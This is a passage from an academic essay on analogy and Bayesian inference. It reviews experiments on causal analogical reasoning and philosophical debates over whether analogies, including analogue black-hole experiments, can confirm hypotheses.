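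By the second round, subjects had seen every combination, and the difference between the groups disappeared. People in all three groups were sure that squares interacted only with squares from their own colour group, even when the square was new and they hadn't yet seen it interact with anything. A Bayesian model predicts that differences in priors will disappear as evidence accumulates. But almost any theory on which people notice the right answer when they see it would predict the same, so the first round is the more informative test.

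### Where the model's numbers miss

The model also predicts the size of the differences between the groups. It gives each training game a prior weight of 1 and adds two baseline structures, each with a weight of 0.5. Suppose the baselines fit the first observations equally well but make opposite predictions, and training games with the wrong structure fit too badly to count. The probability of the test structure is then 0.5 with no relevant training, 1.5/2 = 0.75 with one relevant game, and 2.5/3, or about 0.83, with two. The first relevant game should therefore have about three times as much effect as the second.

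People didn't match this closely. Those with one exposure were less certain than the model predicted. Adding the Infinite Relational Model improved the fit for nearly every group and question, but it made the learner less confident than people with two exposures were that squares from the same colour group would interact.

Battleday and Griffiths suggest that people who had seen the same structure twice might have concluded that only the colours change, never the structure. They found some support for this. When they added a game with a different structure to the two matching ones, people became less sure. The change had no effect on the groups that had seen the structure once or not at all.

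If this explanation is right, people had learned something that isn't in any single remembered game. Hierarchical Bayesian models are designed to represent this kind of knowledge. They treat each situation as a draw from a higher-level distribution and learn about that distribution too. For example, someone who has studied many businesses might infer that success usually has several interacting causes. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* points out that such a learner can pool information from many situations and find regularities that no single one could support. The misfit is a reason to think that people do some of this pooling even after two games, although averaging over separate memories matches the overall pattern.

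The other problem is that, to make the combined model fit people's judgments, Battleday and Griffiths had to give building a new theory a prior weight of 600, compared with roughly 1 for each structure from training. Taken literally, these weights mean that someone who had just played two games would start out more than 99% sure that neither would help with the third.

The Infinite Relational Model allows so many theories that it gives little probability to each set of observations. Four objects can be sorted into classes in 15 ways, and ten objects in 115,975. The model's evidence was therefore much lower than that of a structure that fitted the test game, and only a huge prior in the model's favor could make up the difference. Battleday and Griffiths suggest that people consider fewer alternatives than the model does. For example, they might keep the classes they have already found and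 ask only whether the new square belongs to a class of its own.

This is reasonable, but it means the experiment supports the idea of uncertainty about new structures better than it supports this particular model of it. It also weakens Battleday and Griffiths' suggestion that older people reduce new situations to familiar ones because they have accumulated more structures, and that some apparent cognitive decline may simply reflect this. If the weight on a new theory were 1, a person with nine remembered structures would start with a 10% probability of needing a new one. With a weight of 600, that probability would still be over 98%, and it would fall to half only when the person had 600 remembered structures.

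### How the model changes structure mapping

Battleday and Griffiths drop structure mapping's one-to-one rule by matching new objects to remembered classes. A forager who enters a new valley with three kinds of predator can assign all three to a class learned from a valley that had only one kind. A learner who is unsure where an object belongs can spread probability over several classes. The learner favours a one-to-one match only when the data support it.

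This gives a reason for a constraint that structure-mapping theory simply imposes, but dropping the constraint can leave candidate inferences ill defined. A blockmodel avoids this problem because it predicts only whether two objects will interact, and knowing their classes is enough for that.

Battleday and Griffiths also interpret systematicity in Bayesian terms. In their account, the more deeply the structures behind two situations match, the better each predicts the other, and so the higher the posterior probability of the match. They write that models with higher evidence are "by definition more systematic matches". But evidence can be high without any deep structure. Suppose a learner remembers a box of toys in which each pair had a 0.01 probability of interacting. If ten pairs in a new box don't interact, the evidence for the old box is about 0.90, even though the two boxes share no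 connected system of relations in Gentner's sense.

The blockmodels in the experiment couldn't test this interpretation anyway, because they contain no higher-order relations. They could record that hot things pass heat to cold ones, but not that the temperature difference causes the flow. *A probabilistic model of theory formation* acknowledges that such simple representations capture only some aspects of people's theories. Battleday and Griffiths say their framework could accommodate richer ones, including higher-order relations. If so, researchers could check whether the posterior favours the mappings that people find systematic.

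The model translates analogy into Bayesian inference much better than one that turns match scores into probabilities. Its likelihoods come from counts of past interactions, and it would assign a probability to the new observations whether or not anyone called the process analogy. However, it translates only analogies about which objects interact, and it doesn't attempt to translate Bayesian inference into analogy.

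The evidence that analogy and Bayesian inference share a task is more limited. Battleday and Griffiths correctly predicted the order of the three groups in advance. But the same order would result if a memory became easier to retrieve with each use, and the more precise fit depended on a weight chosen after the results were known. The subjects also may not have needed to map one game onto another. Since colour always matched class, they could have learned the rule "squares of the same colour interact" and applied it directly, much as Kemp and Jern's model applies an abstract rule to new groups of cards.

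The experiment wasn't designed to test for a shared mechanism, and Battleday and Griffiths place their framework at Marr's computational level. Calculating the full average would take a lot of computation. With ten new objects and three remembered classes, there are 59,049 ways to sort the objects for each remembered situation. People might instead retrieve two or three situations, as MAC/FAC does, and combine only those. After two training games, the two procedures would give nearly the same answers.

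## Causal knowledge and confidence in an analogical inference

The blockmodels in Battleday and Griffiths's account record which objects interact, but not whether one thing causes or prevents another. This matters when someone uses an analogy to predict an outcome, because a worse match between source and target can make the inference stronger. If someone lit a campfire in the rain, a second fire with the same wood and lighter should light more easily on a dry day, even though the two scenes would be more alike if it were raining again.

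Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010), in *Analogical and Category-Based Inference*, proposed a Bayesian model that explains such cases. The reasoner first learns from the source how strong each cause is, then finds the mapping. The reasoner then carries the causal links and their strengths over to the target and uses them to calculate how probable the effect is there. SME would instead infer the effect by copying a statement from the source.

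### How the model combines causes

A generative cause tends to produce an effect, and a preventive cause tends to stop it. Each has a strength between 0 and 1. For a generative cause, this is the probability that it produces the effect on its own. For a preventive cause, it is the probability that it blocks an effect that would otherwise have occurred. With two generative causes and one preventive cause, the probability of the effect *e* is

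$$P(e) = \big[\,1-(1-w_0)(1-w_1)(1-w_2)\,\big]\,(1-w_P)$$

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the strengths of the generative causes, *w*ₚ is the strength of the preventive cause, and *w*₀ covers any background causes. The three factors multiplied inside the square brackets give the probability that every generative cause fails.

Suppose there are no background causes, the generative causes have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and the preventive cause has a strength of 0.4. The probability that at least one generative cause works is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. The preventive cause fails to block the effect 60% of the time, so the probability of the effect is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Removing only the preventive cause would raise this probability to 0.8, while removing only the stronger generative cause would lower it to 0.3.

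People rarely know these strengths, and an analogy often gives them just one example to learn from. Holyoak and colleagues assume that every possible value of a strength is equally probable at first, so each strength averages 0.5. If all three causes are present in the source and the effect occurs, Bayes' rule lowers the average strength of the preventive cause to 0.33 but raises that of each generative cause only to 0.52. The preventive cause's strength changes more because that cause clearly failed this time, whereas any of the generative causes, including the background ones, could have produced the effect.

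The reasoner then applies these updated beliefs to the target. The general version of the model allows a cause to be somewhat stronger or weaker in the target than in the source, but Holyoak and colleagues assumed in their experiments that strengths carry over exactly. They offer no theory of how people find the mapping, and mostly used situations where it was obvious.

### Dropping a preventive cause

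In their first experiment, 40 students read about fictional animals called trovids. The first trovid had three gene mutations. Two tended to produce dry, flaky skin and one tended to prevent it. Half the students learned that this trovid had flaky skin, and half that it didn't. All the students then considered a second trovid with some or all of the same mutations, and estimated how many of 100 animals just like it would have flaky skin.

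| Mutations in the second trovid | First had flaky skin: people | First had flaky skin: model | First didn't: people | First didn't: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generative, one preventive | 74 | 60 | 19 | 31 |
| Two generative | 95 | 90 | 92 | 86 |
| One generative, one preventive | 29 | 52 | 18 | 26 |

When the first trovid had flaky skin, removing the preventive mutation from the second raised the average estimate from 74 to 95. Holyoak and colleagues argue that earlier models of analogy predict the opposite, because those models make an inference more acceptable as the overall mapping improves. Removing the mutation makes the mapping worse, since the two trovids then have one fewer feature in common.

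The model gets the order right in both groups, and it has no free parameters to fit to the data. Its exact values are less accurate. It gives 52 for an animal with one generative and one preventive mutation, while people said 29.

Reasoning from effects to causes produces a different pattern. Someone who sees wet grass has less reason to think it rained if a sprinkler is running. In the second experiment, 20 students learned that both trovids had flaky skin and judged how likely it was that an unreported generative mutation was present in the second trovid and had caused its flaky skin. The average rating was 45 when the other generative mutation was the only one known to be present, and 74 when the preventive mutation was present too, presumably because one generative mutation seemed less likely to have overcome the preventive mutation alone.

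The model predicts this rise partly because it assumes that the preventive mutation weakens only the causes already known to be present, not the one in question. Holyoak and colleagues justify this assumption by the order in which the question presented the mutations. If the preventive mutation weakened all the causes equally, its strength would cancel out of the calculation. The predicted rise would be much smaller and come only from the reasoner's estimate of how common such causes are.

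These comparisons were between two animals of the same kind, but a third experiment used a more distant analogy, between liquids that solidify when mixed and stars that fuse. The average judgments about an unseen cause didn't differ reliably between conditions. Holyoak and colleagues then divided the 31 students they analysed into two groups by their pattern of answers. Seventeen followed the predicted pattern and 14 showed roughly the reverse, perhaps because they treated the unseen cause as an effect. But sorting people by their answers tends to produce groups with distinct patterns, so the split is weak support for the model.

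### When a preventive cause identifies the source

A preventive cause can also help people choose between sources. Lee and Holyoak (2010), in *Causal Models Interact with Structure Mapping to Guide Analogical Inference*, tested this with 45 students, who read about two types of a fictional liver disease in rats. In both types, a hormone and an enzyme each tended to cause the disease. In type A, the immune system responded to the enzyme by making an antibody that blocked the enzyme's effect. In type B, it responded to the hormone by making an antibody that blocked the hormone's effect.

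The students then read about human patients and estimated the probability of each type. When the report named "hormone A" and "enzyme A", the source was obvious, and the antibody lowered the average estimate for type A from 92 to 74. When the report mentioned only "a hormone" and "an enzyme", the two types fitted equally well unless there was an antibody whose trigger identified one of them. Here the antibody raised the average estimate for the matching type from 41 to 67.

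When the source is ambiguous, the model uses model averaging, as Battleday and Griffiths do. With no antibody and no names, each type has a weight of 0.5. The disease would have a probability of 0.88 if the source were known, so the prediction for either type is half that, 0.44. With the antibody, the source is clear but the enzyme is less effective, so the prediction is 0.81 rather than 0.88. The model therefore explains how the same antibody can both identify the disease and make it less probable.

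### Where analogy ends and causal reasoning begins

Colhoun and Gentner (2009), in *Inference processes in causal analogies*, accept that removing a preventive cause makes the effect seem more likely. They were responding to an earlier version of this finding, which they replicated with similar animals. Removing the preventive cause from the target lowered the average similarity rating from 7.5 to 6.4 but raised the average estimate of the effect's likelihood from 74 to 89.

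Colhoun and Gentner deny that this is a problem for structure mapping. The target descriptions contained no causal links, so people had to infer every link from the source. Colhoun and Gentner think all these candidate inferences should count towards an analogy's strength. They gave 22 students a list of possible inferences about each target, including the links and the effect. The students accepted 81% of them when the target shared all three causes, 54% when it lacked the preventive cause and 41% when it lacked a generative cause. The similarity ratings followed the same order.

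The lists for the last two kinds of target included an extra item, that the missing cause was present, which almost nobody accepted. Without it, the figures would be about 67% and 50%, so the order would not change. But the average measures how much of the source's causal structure people carry over, while the estimate for the effect measures how probable they think one outcome is, which is what someone deciding whether to light a campfire wants to know. A better match can support more inferences overall and still make the most useful one less probable.

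Colhoun and Gentner explain the effect in two steps. Structure mapping carries the causal links from the source to the target, and then ordinary causal reasoning uses them. If so, it shouldn't matter whether people read about the links in the source or directly in the target. In a second study, the target had one generative and one preventive cause. The average estimates for the effect were between 36 and 43, whether the links appeared in the source, appeared in the target or came with no source at all. The average was 66 in another group, which read about the links in the source and also learned that the effect had occurred there.

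Holyoak and colleagues' model fits most of these results too. It gives 0.38 when people don't know whether the effect occurred in the source and 0.54 when they know that it did. But it also predicts a rise from 0.19 to 0.27 for targets with a second preventive cause. Holyoak and colleagues say that the rise occurred for every kind of target, but Colhoun and Gentner found no reliable difference for these targets. Their groups had only about ten people each, so they could easily have missed a small difference.

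Colhoun and Gentner also simulated the division of labour. SME produced the causal links as candidate inferences, each with a support score. A separate step then divided the total support for the generative links by the total support for all links. If every link had equal support, the result would be 0.67 with two generative causes and one preventive cause, and 1 without the preventive cause. People's averages were also higher without the preventive cause, at 89 compared with 74.

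This was a deliberately simple demonstration, and the ratio can't fully explain people's confidence in an inference. It ignores whether the effect occurred in the source, even though this changed people's estimates from 74 to 19 in the trovid experiment. It also treats the effect as certain whenever there is no preventive cause, however weak the generative causes are. Colhoun and Gentner acknowledge that a more complex calculation might do better. Bayesian causal reasoning could replace the ratio without changing SME.

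### Carrying over a ranking or a probability

Myers and Gentner (2017), in *Analogical Inferences in Causal Systems*, defend the same division of labour and ask what people learn from the source about causal strength. They propose that people carry over a higher-order relation, such as "this generative cause is stronger than those two preventive causes combined", rather than probabilities.

In their first experiment, the effect always occurred in the source, and the target always had one generative and one preventive cause. The source had either one generative cause and two preventive ones or two generative causes and one preventive one. If a single generative cause has overcome two preventive causes, it should easily overcome one. The 32 people in the analysis gave an average estimate of 62 when the source had one generative cause and 47 when it had two. Myers and Gentner argue that people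 who carried over probabilities would have had no reason to distinguish the two cases.

But Holyoak and colleagues' formulas do distinguish the two cases, because they assign a generative cause more of the credit for an effect when there are fewer competing causes. The formulas give 0.54 and 0.52, a much smaller gap than people showed. Without background causes, they give 0.44 and 0.37. The Bayesian model gets the direction right but probably understates the difference.

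In the second experiment, the source had one generative cause and two preventive ones, and the effect occurred. The target had the same generative cause, with either one of the same preventive causes or an unfamiliar one. The average estimate was 62 with the familiar preventive cause and 49 with the unfamiliar one. This difference rules out the idea that people learn only how strong the generative cause is. But Holyoak and colleagues' model also learns that the familiar preventive cause is probably weak, and it predicts 0.54 and 0.41, almost exactly the gap Myers and Gentner found.

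To separate the two explanations, researchers could show people many examples from the source. Suppose that, among animals with both a generative and a preventive cause, the effect occurs in 12 of 20 in one condition and 18 of 20 in another. The generative cause usually outweighs the preventive one in both conditions, so people who only rank the causes by strength would make similar predictions about the target. People who carry over the probabilities would give estimates near 60% and 90%.

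Even this wouldn't settle whether causal reasoning belongs inside a theory of analogy. Holyoak and colleagues' own model has a separate mapping step, and they say that the main mapping programs could use the antibody to identify the disease. *Inferring Causal Relations by Analogy*, a later handbook chapter, likewise describes analogical inference as a process that often involves building a causal model and then running it. Gentner's group would accept nearly all of this but would call the last step causal reasoning. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to count that step as part of analogy.

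A better test of the boundary would examine whether the causal calculation can change the mapping. Suppose two mappings match the same amount of structure, but one makes a known outcome in the target much more probable. If people prefer that mapping because of the outcome, the calculation must influence the mapping step, and it would be wrong to claim that mapping always finishes before causal reasoning begins. The experiments on trovids and liver disease don't test this, because people never learned an outcome that could help them choose between mappings.

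On either group's account, analogy and probabilistic inference are compatible as two stages of thinking rather than as a single process, much as Gentner suggested in response to Tenenbaum and Griffiths.

### When the target changes beliefs about the source

If people treat an analogy as a hypothesis with a probability, evidence about the target should affect their confidence in the analogy and in the source. Rogers and Landy (2017) tested this in *Beyond candidate inferences* with 300 adults online and excluded about a quarter of them for failing an attention check.

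The participants read about a fictional brain chemical called FCS. Scientists disagreed about whether exachrome or nuwen drove its production in humans. A scientist suggested that rats might produce FCS in a similar way, using the related chemicals endochrome and oowen. The human brain was the source of the analogy, and the rat brain was the target. Researchers then gave rats a hormone that increased endochrome, expecting FCS to rise. One group of participants learned that FCS had risen, another that it hadn't, and a third that the results weren't out yet.

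On a scale from 0 to 1, people's average confidence that endochrome produced FCS in rats was 0.47 higher after a success than after a failure. Their confidence that exachrome produced it in humans was also 0.14 higher, although nobody had collected new evidence about humans. Their confidence that the two species worked similarly was 0.09 higher.

Rogers and Landy explain this with a Bayesian network, a model that represents how the probabilities of different claims depend on one another. If the analogy is true, whatever holds in humans holds in rats. If it is false, knowing about humans doesn't help predict what happens in rats.

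For example, suppose the analogy has a prior of 0.5 and exachrome has a prior of 0.7, with nuwen as the only alternative. If the analogy is false, endochrome and oowen are equally probable. The probability that endochrome produces FCS in rats is then (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. To keep things simple, treat the experiment as conclusive:

| | Before the experiment | After a success | After a failure |
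|---|---|---|---|
| Exachrome produces FCS in humans | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| The analogy is true | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

A success raises confidence in the analogy only if the analogy made that success more probable. If exachrome and nuwen had started out equally probable, a success would have raised the probability of exachrome to 0.75 but left that of the analogy at 0.5, because the success would have been equally probable whether the analogy was true or false. This may partly explain why people's confidence in the analogy changed less than their confidence about humans. But Rogers and Landy's network, fitted to the participants' answers, still predicted a difference of 0.11 to 0.20 in confidence in the analogy, more than the observed 0.09.

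One-way projection doesn't predict these changes. On that view, the analogy only supplies a candidate inference about the target. The experiment shows whether that inference is true, but gives people no reason to revise their beliefs about the source. Holyoak and colleagues' published calculations also run from source to target, though one could apply Bayes' rule to the same model to reason from target to source.

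Colhoun and Gentner note that structure mapping can also produce candidate inferences from target to source, so someone who learned that endochrome produces FCS in rats could infer that exachrome does so in humans. But the mapping doesn't determine how much confidence to place in that inference, or how far a failed prediction should reduce confidence in the analogy. Rogers and Landy therefore present their results as extending existing theories, not refuting them.

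The choice of rats and humans makes the results harder to interpret. The two species inherited much of their brain structure from a common ancestor, so people may have been reasoning about shared biology, as scientists do when they use animals to study human disease. Rogers and Landy report consistent but weaker effects for more distant comparisons, such as one between ions in supercooled glass and the economic decisions of nations. It is also unclear whether people treat an analogy as a theory that can be true or false, or whether they take a successful prediction as a sign that the two situations share structure not yet observed.

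## Whether an analogy can confirm a hypothesis

Rogers and Landy's participants became more confident about human brains when an experiment on rats succeeded. Whether they were right to do so is a question for the philosophy of science, and it is easy to state in Bayesian terms. If *H* is a hypothesis about the target and *E* is evidence about the source, *E* confirms *H* when

$$P(H \mid E) > P(H)$$

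An analogy incrementally confirms a hypothesis *H* if it raises the probability of *H*, even slightly. In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha (2022) distinguishes this from strong confirmation, which raises the posterior above some high threshold, and from plausibility, which requires only that *H* have a large enough prior to take seriously. Most philosophers accept that analogies can make a hypothesis plausible, but there is dispute about whether they can also confirm it.

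John Stuart Mill thought an analogy could confirm a hypothesis. His rule was that if two things share nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they share any further property is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives two reasons why this rule fails. The fraction depends on how one counts properties, which is Goodman's problem again. And the known properties aren't a random sample, because people who argue from an analogy tend to mention the similarities and leave out the differences.

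### What a good analogical argument needs

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse set out three stricter requirements. The source and target must share observable properties, not just equations. In the source, these properties must be causally related to the property the reasoner wants to infer. And the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source.

The causal requirement blocks some very bad arguments. In *Modelling Analogical Reasoning*, Votsis gives the example of inferring that chalk is as hard as diamond because both contain carbon. Containing carbon doesn't make a thing hard, so the inference fails.

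But the requirements also block some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as their colour, their crooked path and their ability to melt metal. Pointed rods attracted the fluid, so he suggested that they might attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to points. Hesse also thought that the water analogy for heat became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat isn't conserved, since conservation is central to the flow of fluids. That seems too strict, because a learner can use the analogy to infer that a temperature difference makes heat flow without assuming that heat is conserved.

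Bartha's own account, from his 2010 book, has two conditions. First, the reasoner must spell out the "prior association", the connection in the source between the known similarities and the property to be inferred. This can be a cause, a correlation or a mathematical proof. Second, there must be potential for generalisation, meaning that nothing critical to that connection is known to lack a counterpart in the target.

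For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. The analogous hypothesis is that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Extending the proof for rectangles confirms this, while counting similarities between rectangles and boxes would not. The proof relies on the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The same is true of three positive numbers, and applying it to the areas of the three faces that meet at a corner of a box shows that the cube has the largest volume.

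An analogy from nineteenth-century physics was less successful. Some physicists thought that atoms might vibrate like strings or tuning forks. If so, the frequencies of light from hydrogen should be whole-number multiples of one basic frequency. In 1871 George Stoney found that some of them were, but the multiples were 20, 27 and 32, and many of the other frequencies that the theory predicted were missing. The idea was worth investigating, but on closer inspection it lacked potential for generalisation.

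### When the similarity is old news

Bartha's conditions are meant to establish plausibility, and a version of the problem of old evidence is a reason not to expect more from most analogies. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. Astronomers already knew of these similarities. A Bayesian who is certain of the evidence *E* gives it a probability of 1, so *P*(*H* | *E*) equals *P*(*H*), and pointing out the similarity can't confirm the hypothesis *H*. If the hypothesis is new, it may also have no prior for the evidence to raise.

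One reply is that analogies help to set the prior. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought they were among the most important ways of showing that a hypothesis is plausible enough for later observations to make it the most probable one. The prior can matter a great deal. If an observation is 50 times as probable when a hypothesis is true as when it is false, it raises a prior of 0.02 to about 0.5, but a prior of 0.0001 to only about 0.005.

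Some Bayesians also let people revise their priors when they notice the importance of something they already knew, as archaeologists often do with old finds. These Bayesians don't offer a rule for how large the revision should be. Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a rule for raising probabilities without new evidence will consider a set of bets fair even though it is certain to lose money.

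The problem doesn't arise if the evidence is new. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a synthetic drug, meperidine, and saw their tails curve into an S, an effect that researchers had seen only with morphine. He suggested that the drug might relieve pain as morphine does, and later tests showed that it did. Nobody had known that meperidine affected the tails this way, so the observation could raise the probability that the drug was a painkiller.

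### Black holes and dumb holes

Schaumann could go on to test meperidine directly. Cases are harder when nobody can inspect the target. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should give off heat radiation, but the radiation from the black holes that astronomers can detect would be far too weak to observe.

In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying fluids instead. If water drains from a bath faster than sound travels through it, sound from below the drain can't escape upwards, just as light can't escape from a black hole. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, meaning a mute one. The equations for sound in the moving fluid have the same form as Hawking's equations for light near a black hole, and they predict that a dumb hole emits faint sound waves. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported signs of this in an extremely cold gas called a Bose–Einstein condensate.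 He measured correlations between paired particles on opposite sides of the horizon, which nobody could do with a real black hole.

Two unrelated systems could have the same mathematical form, so matching equations aren't enough to make a fluid experiment evidence about black holes. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, argue that the experiment bears on black holes through an assumption common to both systems. Hawking's calculation traces the radiation back to waves so short that current theories of spacetime probably don't apply to them. The calculation for fluids has the same weakness, since it includes waves shorter than the distance between molecules. Both predictions are reliable only if the physics at these tiny scales makes little difference to the radiation.

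Their Bayesian network contains four claims:

- *X*: physics at extremely short wavelengths has no significant effect on the radiation.
- *M*: Hawking's model describes black holes adequately.
- *A*: the matching model describes the fluid adequately.
- *E*: the experiment detects radiation from the fluid.

If *X* is true, *M* and *A* are both more probable, and if *A* is true, *E* is more probable. Seeing the radiation therefore makes *A* more probable, which makes *X* more probable, which in turn makes *M* more probable.

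Suppose *X* has a prior of 0.6. If *X* is true, Hawking's model is adequate with a probability of 0.8 and the fluid model with a probability of 0.9. If *X* is false, these fall to 0.2 and 0.3. The experiment detects radiation with a probability of 0.9 if the fluid model is adequate and 0.1 if it isn't. Then

$$P(E \mid X) = (0.9 \times 0.9) + (0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.82$$

$$P(E \mid \text{not } X) = (0.3 \times 0.9) + (0.7 \times 0.1) = 0.34$$

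Bayes' rule raises the probability of *X* from 0.6 to 0.78. This raises the probability of *M* from (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.56 to 0.67. The experiment has therefore confirmed Hawking's model of black holes, though nobody has observed a black hole radiating.

Further experiments with different materials, such as liquid helium or light in glass, would add less and less. The last column below shows what happens if *X* has no bearing on black holes:

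| Successful experiments | Probability of *X* | Probability of *M*, with the link | Probability of *M*, without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even with the link, the probability of *M* can never exceed 0.8, because that is its probability when *X* is certain. In general, the largest possible increase is

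$$\big(1 - P(X)\big)\,\big(P(M \mid X) - P(M \mid \text{not } X)\big)$$

which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 here. If *X* had started at 0.9, the experiments could have added at most 0.06. Thébault, in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), had stressed how quickly a range of experiments could amplify the confirmation. The formula shows that it can indeed grow quickly but stops well short of certainty.

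Dardashti and colleagues also claim to prove that experiments on well-understood materials teach us less about black holes, but this isn't always true. The effect depends on why scientists trust the fluid model. In the example, the fluid model has a prior of 0.66, and one success leaves *M* at 0.67. Suppose scientists raise that prior to 0.72. If they do so because they think the model would probably be adequate even if *X* were false, one success leaves *M* at 0.64. If they do so because the model is certain to be adequate when *X* is true, *M* ends up at 0.68.

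### Whether the network assumes what it should prove

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that the network begs the question. Physicists want to know whether black holes behave as Hawking's model predicts, and whether they belong in the same class as dumb holes. Drawing an arrow from *X* to *M* assumes that black holes and dumb holes are connected. Without that arrow, physicists would learn nothing about black holes from laboratory experiments, however many they did.

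Crowther and colleagues compare this to a debate about consciousness. A functionalist thinks that anything with the right organisation is conscious, perhaps even the population of China taken as a whole. A dualist gives that principle a probability of only 0.01. If both accepted a network like the one above, each observation of a conscious human would slightly raise the probability that China is conscious. The dualist would reasonably object that watching humans doesn't address the question.

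In a preprint of *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha makes a similar point with two boxes. Someone tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, puts a coin biased towards heads in each box. If it lands tails, both boxes get coins biased towards tails. Someone then takes one box out of the room and tosses the coin from the other. It lands heads, which makes it more probable that the coin in the missing box is also biased towards heads. If the first toss was fair and the biased coins land on their favoured side 80% of the time, that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The inference is sound only because the same toss determined what went into both boxes. Nobody has observed a comparable process that determines the properties of both black holes and fluids.

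A Bayesian who is unsure about the link can give it a probability as well. If that probability is 0.2, one successful experiment raises the probability of *M* only from 0.56 to 0.58, and no number of experiments can raise it above 0.61. The experiments can't change the 0.2 either, because their results are equally probable whether or not the link exists. Crowther and colleagues are therefore right that such experiments can't settle the main question. But the experiments do provide some confirmation unless one is certain that there is no link.

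The amount of confirmation therefore depends on the prior. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, point out that evidence in frontier research often fails to bring people with different priors into agreement. For black holes, two people who disagree about the link could agree about every experiment without their views ever converging.

Theory could provide independent support for the link. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed that short-wavelength physics makes little difference under certain conditions, but nobody knows whether black holes meet them. Crowther and colleagues note that the argument requires a violation of relativity at tiny scales, which other experiments have made unlikely. Gryb, Palacios and Thébault found in *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (2018) that the arguments that best show that microscopic details don't matter within one kind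 of system do poorly at covering different kinds, and vice versa.

Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, think both sides have overstated their case. They agree that the theoretical results don't justify much confidence, but say that the charge of circularity would also rule out good inferences. Galileo, for example, inferred that the moon has mountains from patterns of light and dark that resembled shadows on earth. He had to assume that light behaves the same way on the moon, which nobody had confirmed, yet his observations were surely evidence for the mountains.

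Their alternative goes back to Hesse's account of analogy. Real fluids consist of atoms, so they can't contain the arbitrarily short waves in Hawking's calculation. If a dumb hole radiates anyway, and spacetime also has a smallest scale, then these waves may be less of a problem for Hawking's prediction than they seemed. This makes the experiments relevant to one specific doubt about black holes. But their relevance still depends on the expectation that spacetime has such a scale, and that its effects would be similar to those of atoms in a fluid.

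### Targets that are partly accessible

Bartha thinks an analogy can incrementally confirm a hypothesis only if a background generalisation covers both source and target and has independent support. Research on spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling muscles, meets this requirement. Humans have the gene SMN1 and an imperfect backup, SMN2. Mice have only one such gene and never develop the disease naturally, so researchers delete one copy and alter the other to resemble human SMN2. About 99% of human genes have a counterpart in mice, and biologists can study the disease in both species. If a treatment works in the altered mice, that is therefore evidence that it may work in people, and this research has helped to produce treatments.

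Ship design offers strong confirmation. In the nineteenth century, the engineer William Froude found that two ships of the same shape have comparable resistance from waves if they have the same value of

$$F = \frac{v}{\sqrt{l\,g}}$$

where *v* is the ship's speed, *l* is its length and *g* is the strength of gravity. A model 1/25 as long as the real ship must therefore travel at 1/5 of its speed. This part of the resistance grows with the cube of the length, so the real ship's will be 15,625 times the model's.

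Arguments about the past are often weaker. Ancient Moche clay pots from Peru have odd marks on their necks. Modern potters in the region use similar marks to identify their own pots in a shared kiln, and the local population descends from the Moche. The archaeologist Christopher Donnan suggested that the ancient marks had the same purpose, but claimed only that this explanation was possible. Bartha thinks that explanatory analogies like this rarely confirm a hypothesis because it is hard to rule out rival explanations. From a Bayesian view, this seems too strong, since evidence can raise the probability of one explanation without eliminating the others.

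### Building analogy into the prior

If observation can't establish a link between source and target, perhaps logic can. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to develop an inductive logic, a system of rules for how probable a conclusion is given the evidence. One of his rules gives the probability that the next object belongs to type *i*:

$$\frac{n_i + \lambda\gamma_i}{n + \lambda}$$

Here *nᵢ* of the *n* objects seen so far belonged to that type, *γᵢ* is its prior probability, and *λ* controls how slowly experience overrides the prior.

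Suppose mushrooms can be red or brown and poisonous or edible. Each of the four combinations has a prior of 0.25, and *λ* is 4. After the learner observes one red poisonous mushroom, that combination has a probability of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each. If the next mushroom is brown, it is still as likely to be edible as poisonous. The rule gives the learner no reason to be wary of it, even though both are mushrooms.

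Carnap and his successors therefore looked for rules under which observing one type counts as evidence for similar types. A learner who uses such a rule is reasoning by analogy. The rule might give "brown and poisonous" a probability of 0.24 and "brown and edible" 0.16, in which case a brown mushroom has a 60% chance of being poisonous by Bayes' rule.

This shows that a prior can contain analogy, but someone has to decide which types are similar and how much evidence about one should count towards another. Most of this work also concerns similarity between types, not mappings between situations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Hesse later proposed a general bias towards expecting things that share some properties to share others. Because this bias ignores subject matter, it can't distinguish Franklin's argument about lightning from the one about diamond and chalk.

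### Local facts or a universal scheme

The philosopher John Norton thinks this failure is unavoidable. He thinks no general scheme for analogical arguments will ever work, because each argument is justified by a fact about the particular systems involved. Galileo's inference was good because light travels in straight lines and casts shadows in the same way on the moon as on earth. Norton describes this as "subsumption of the moon into a larger class of illuminated bodies". The analogy helped Galileo notice this common fact, but his inference was justified by the fact rather than the analogy.

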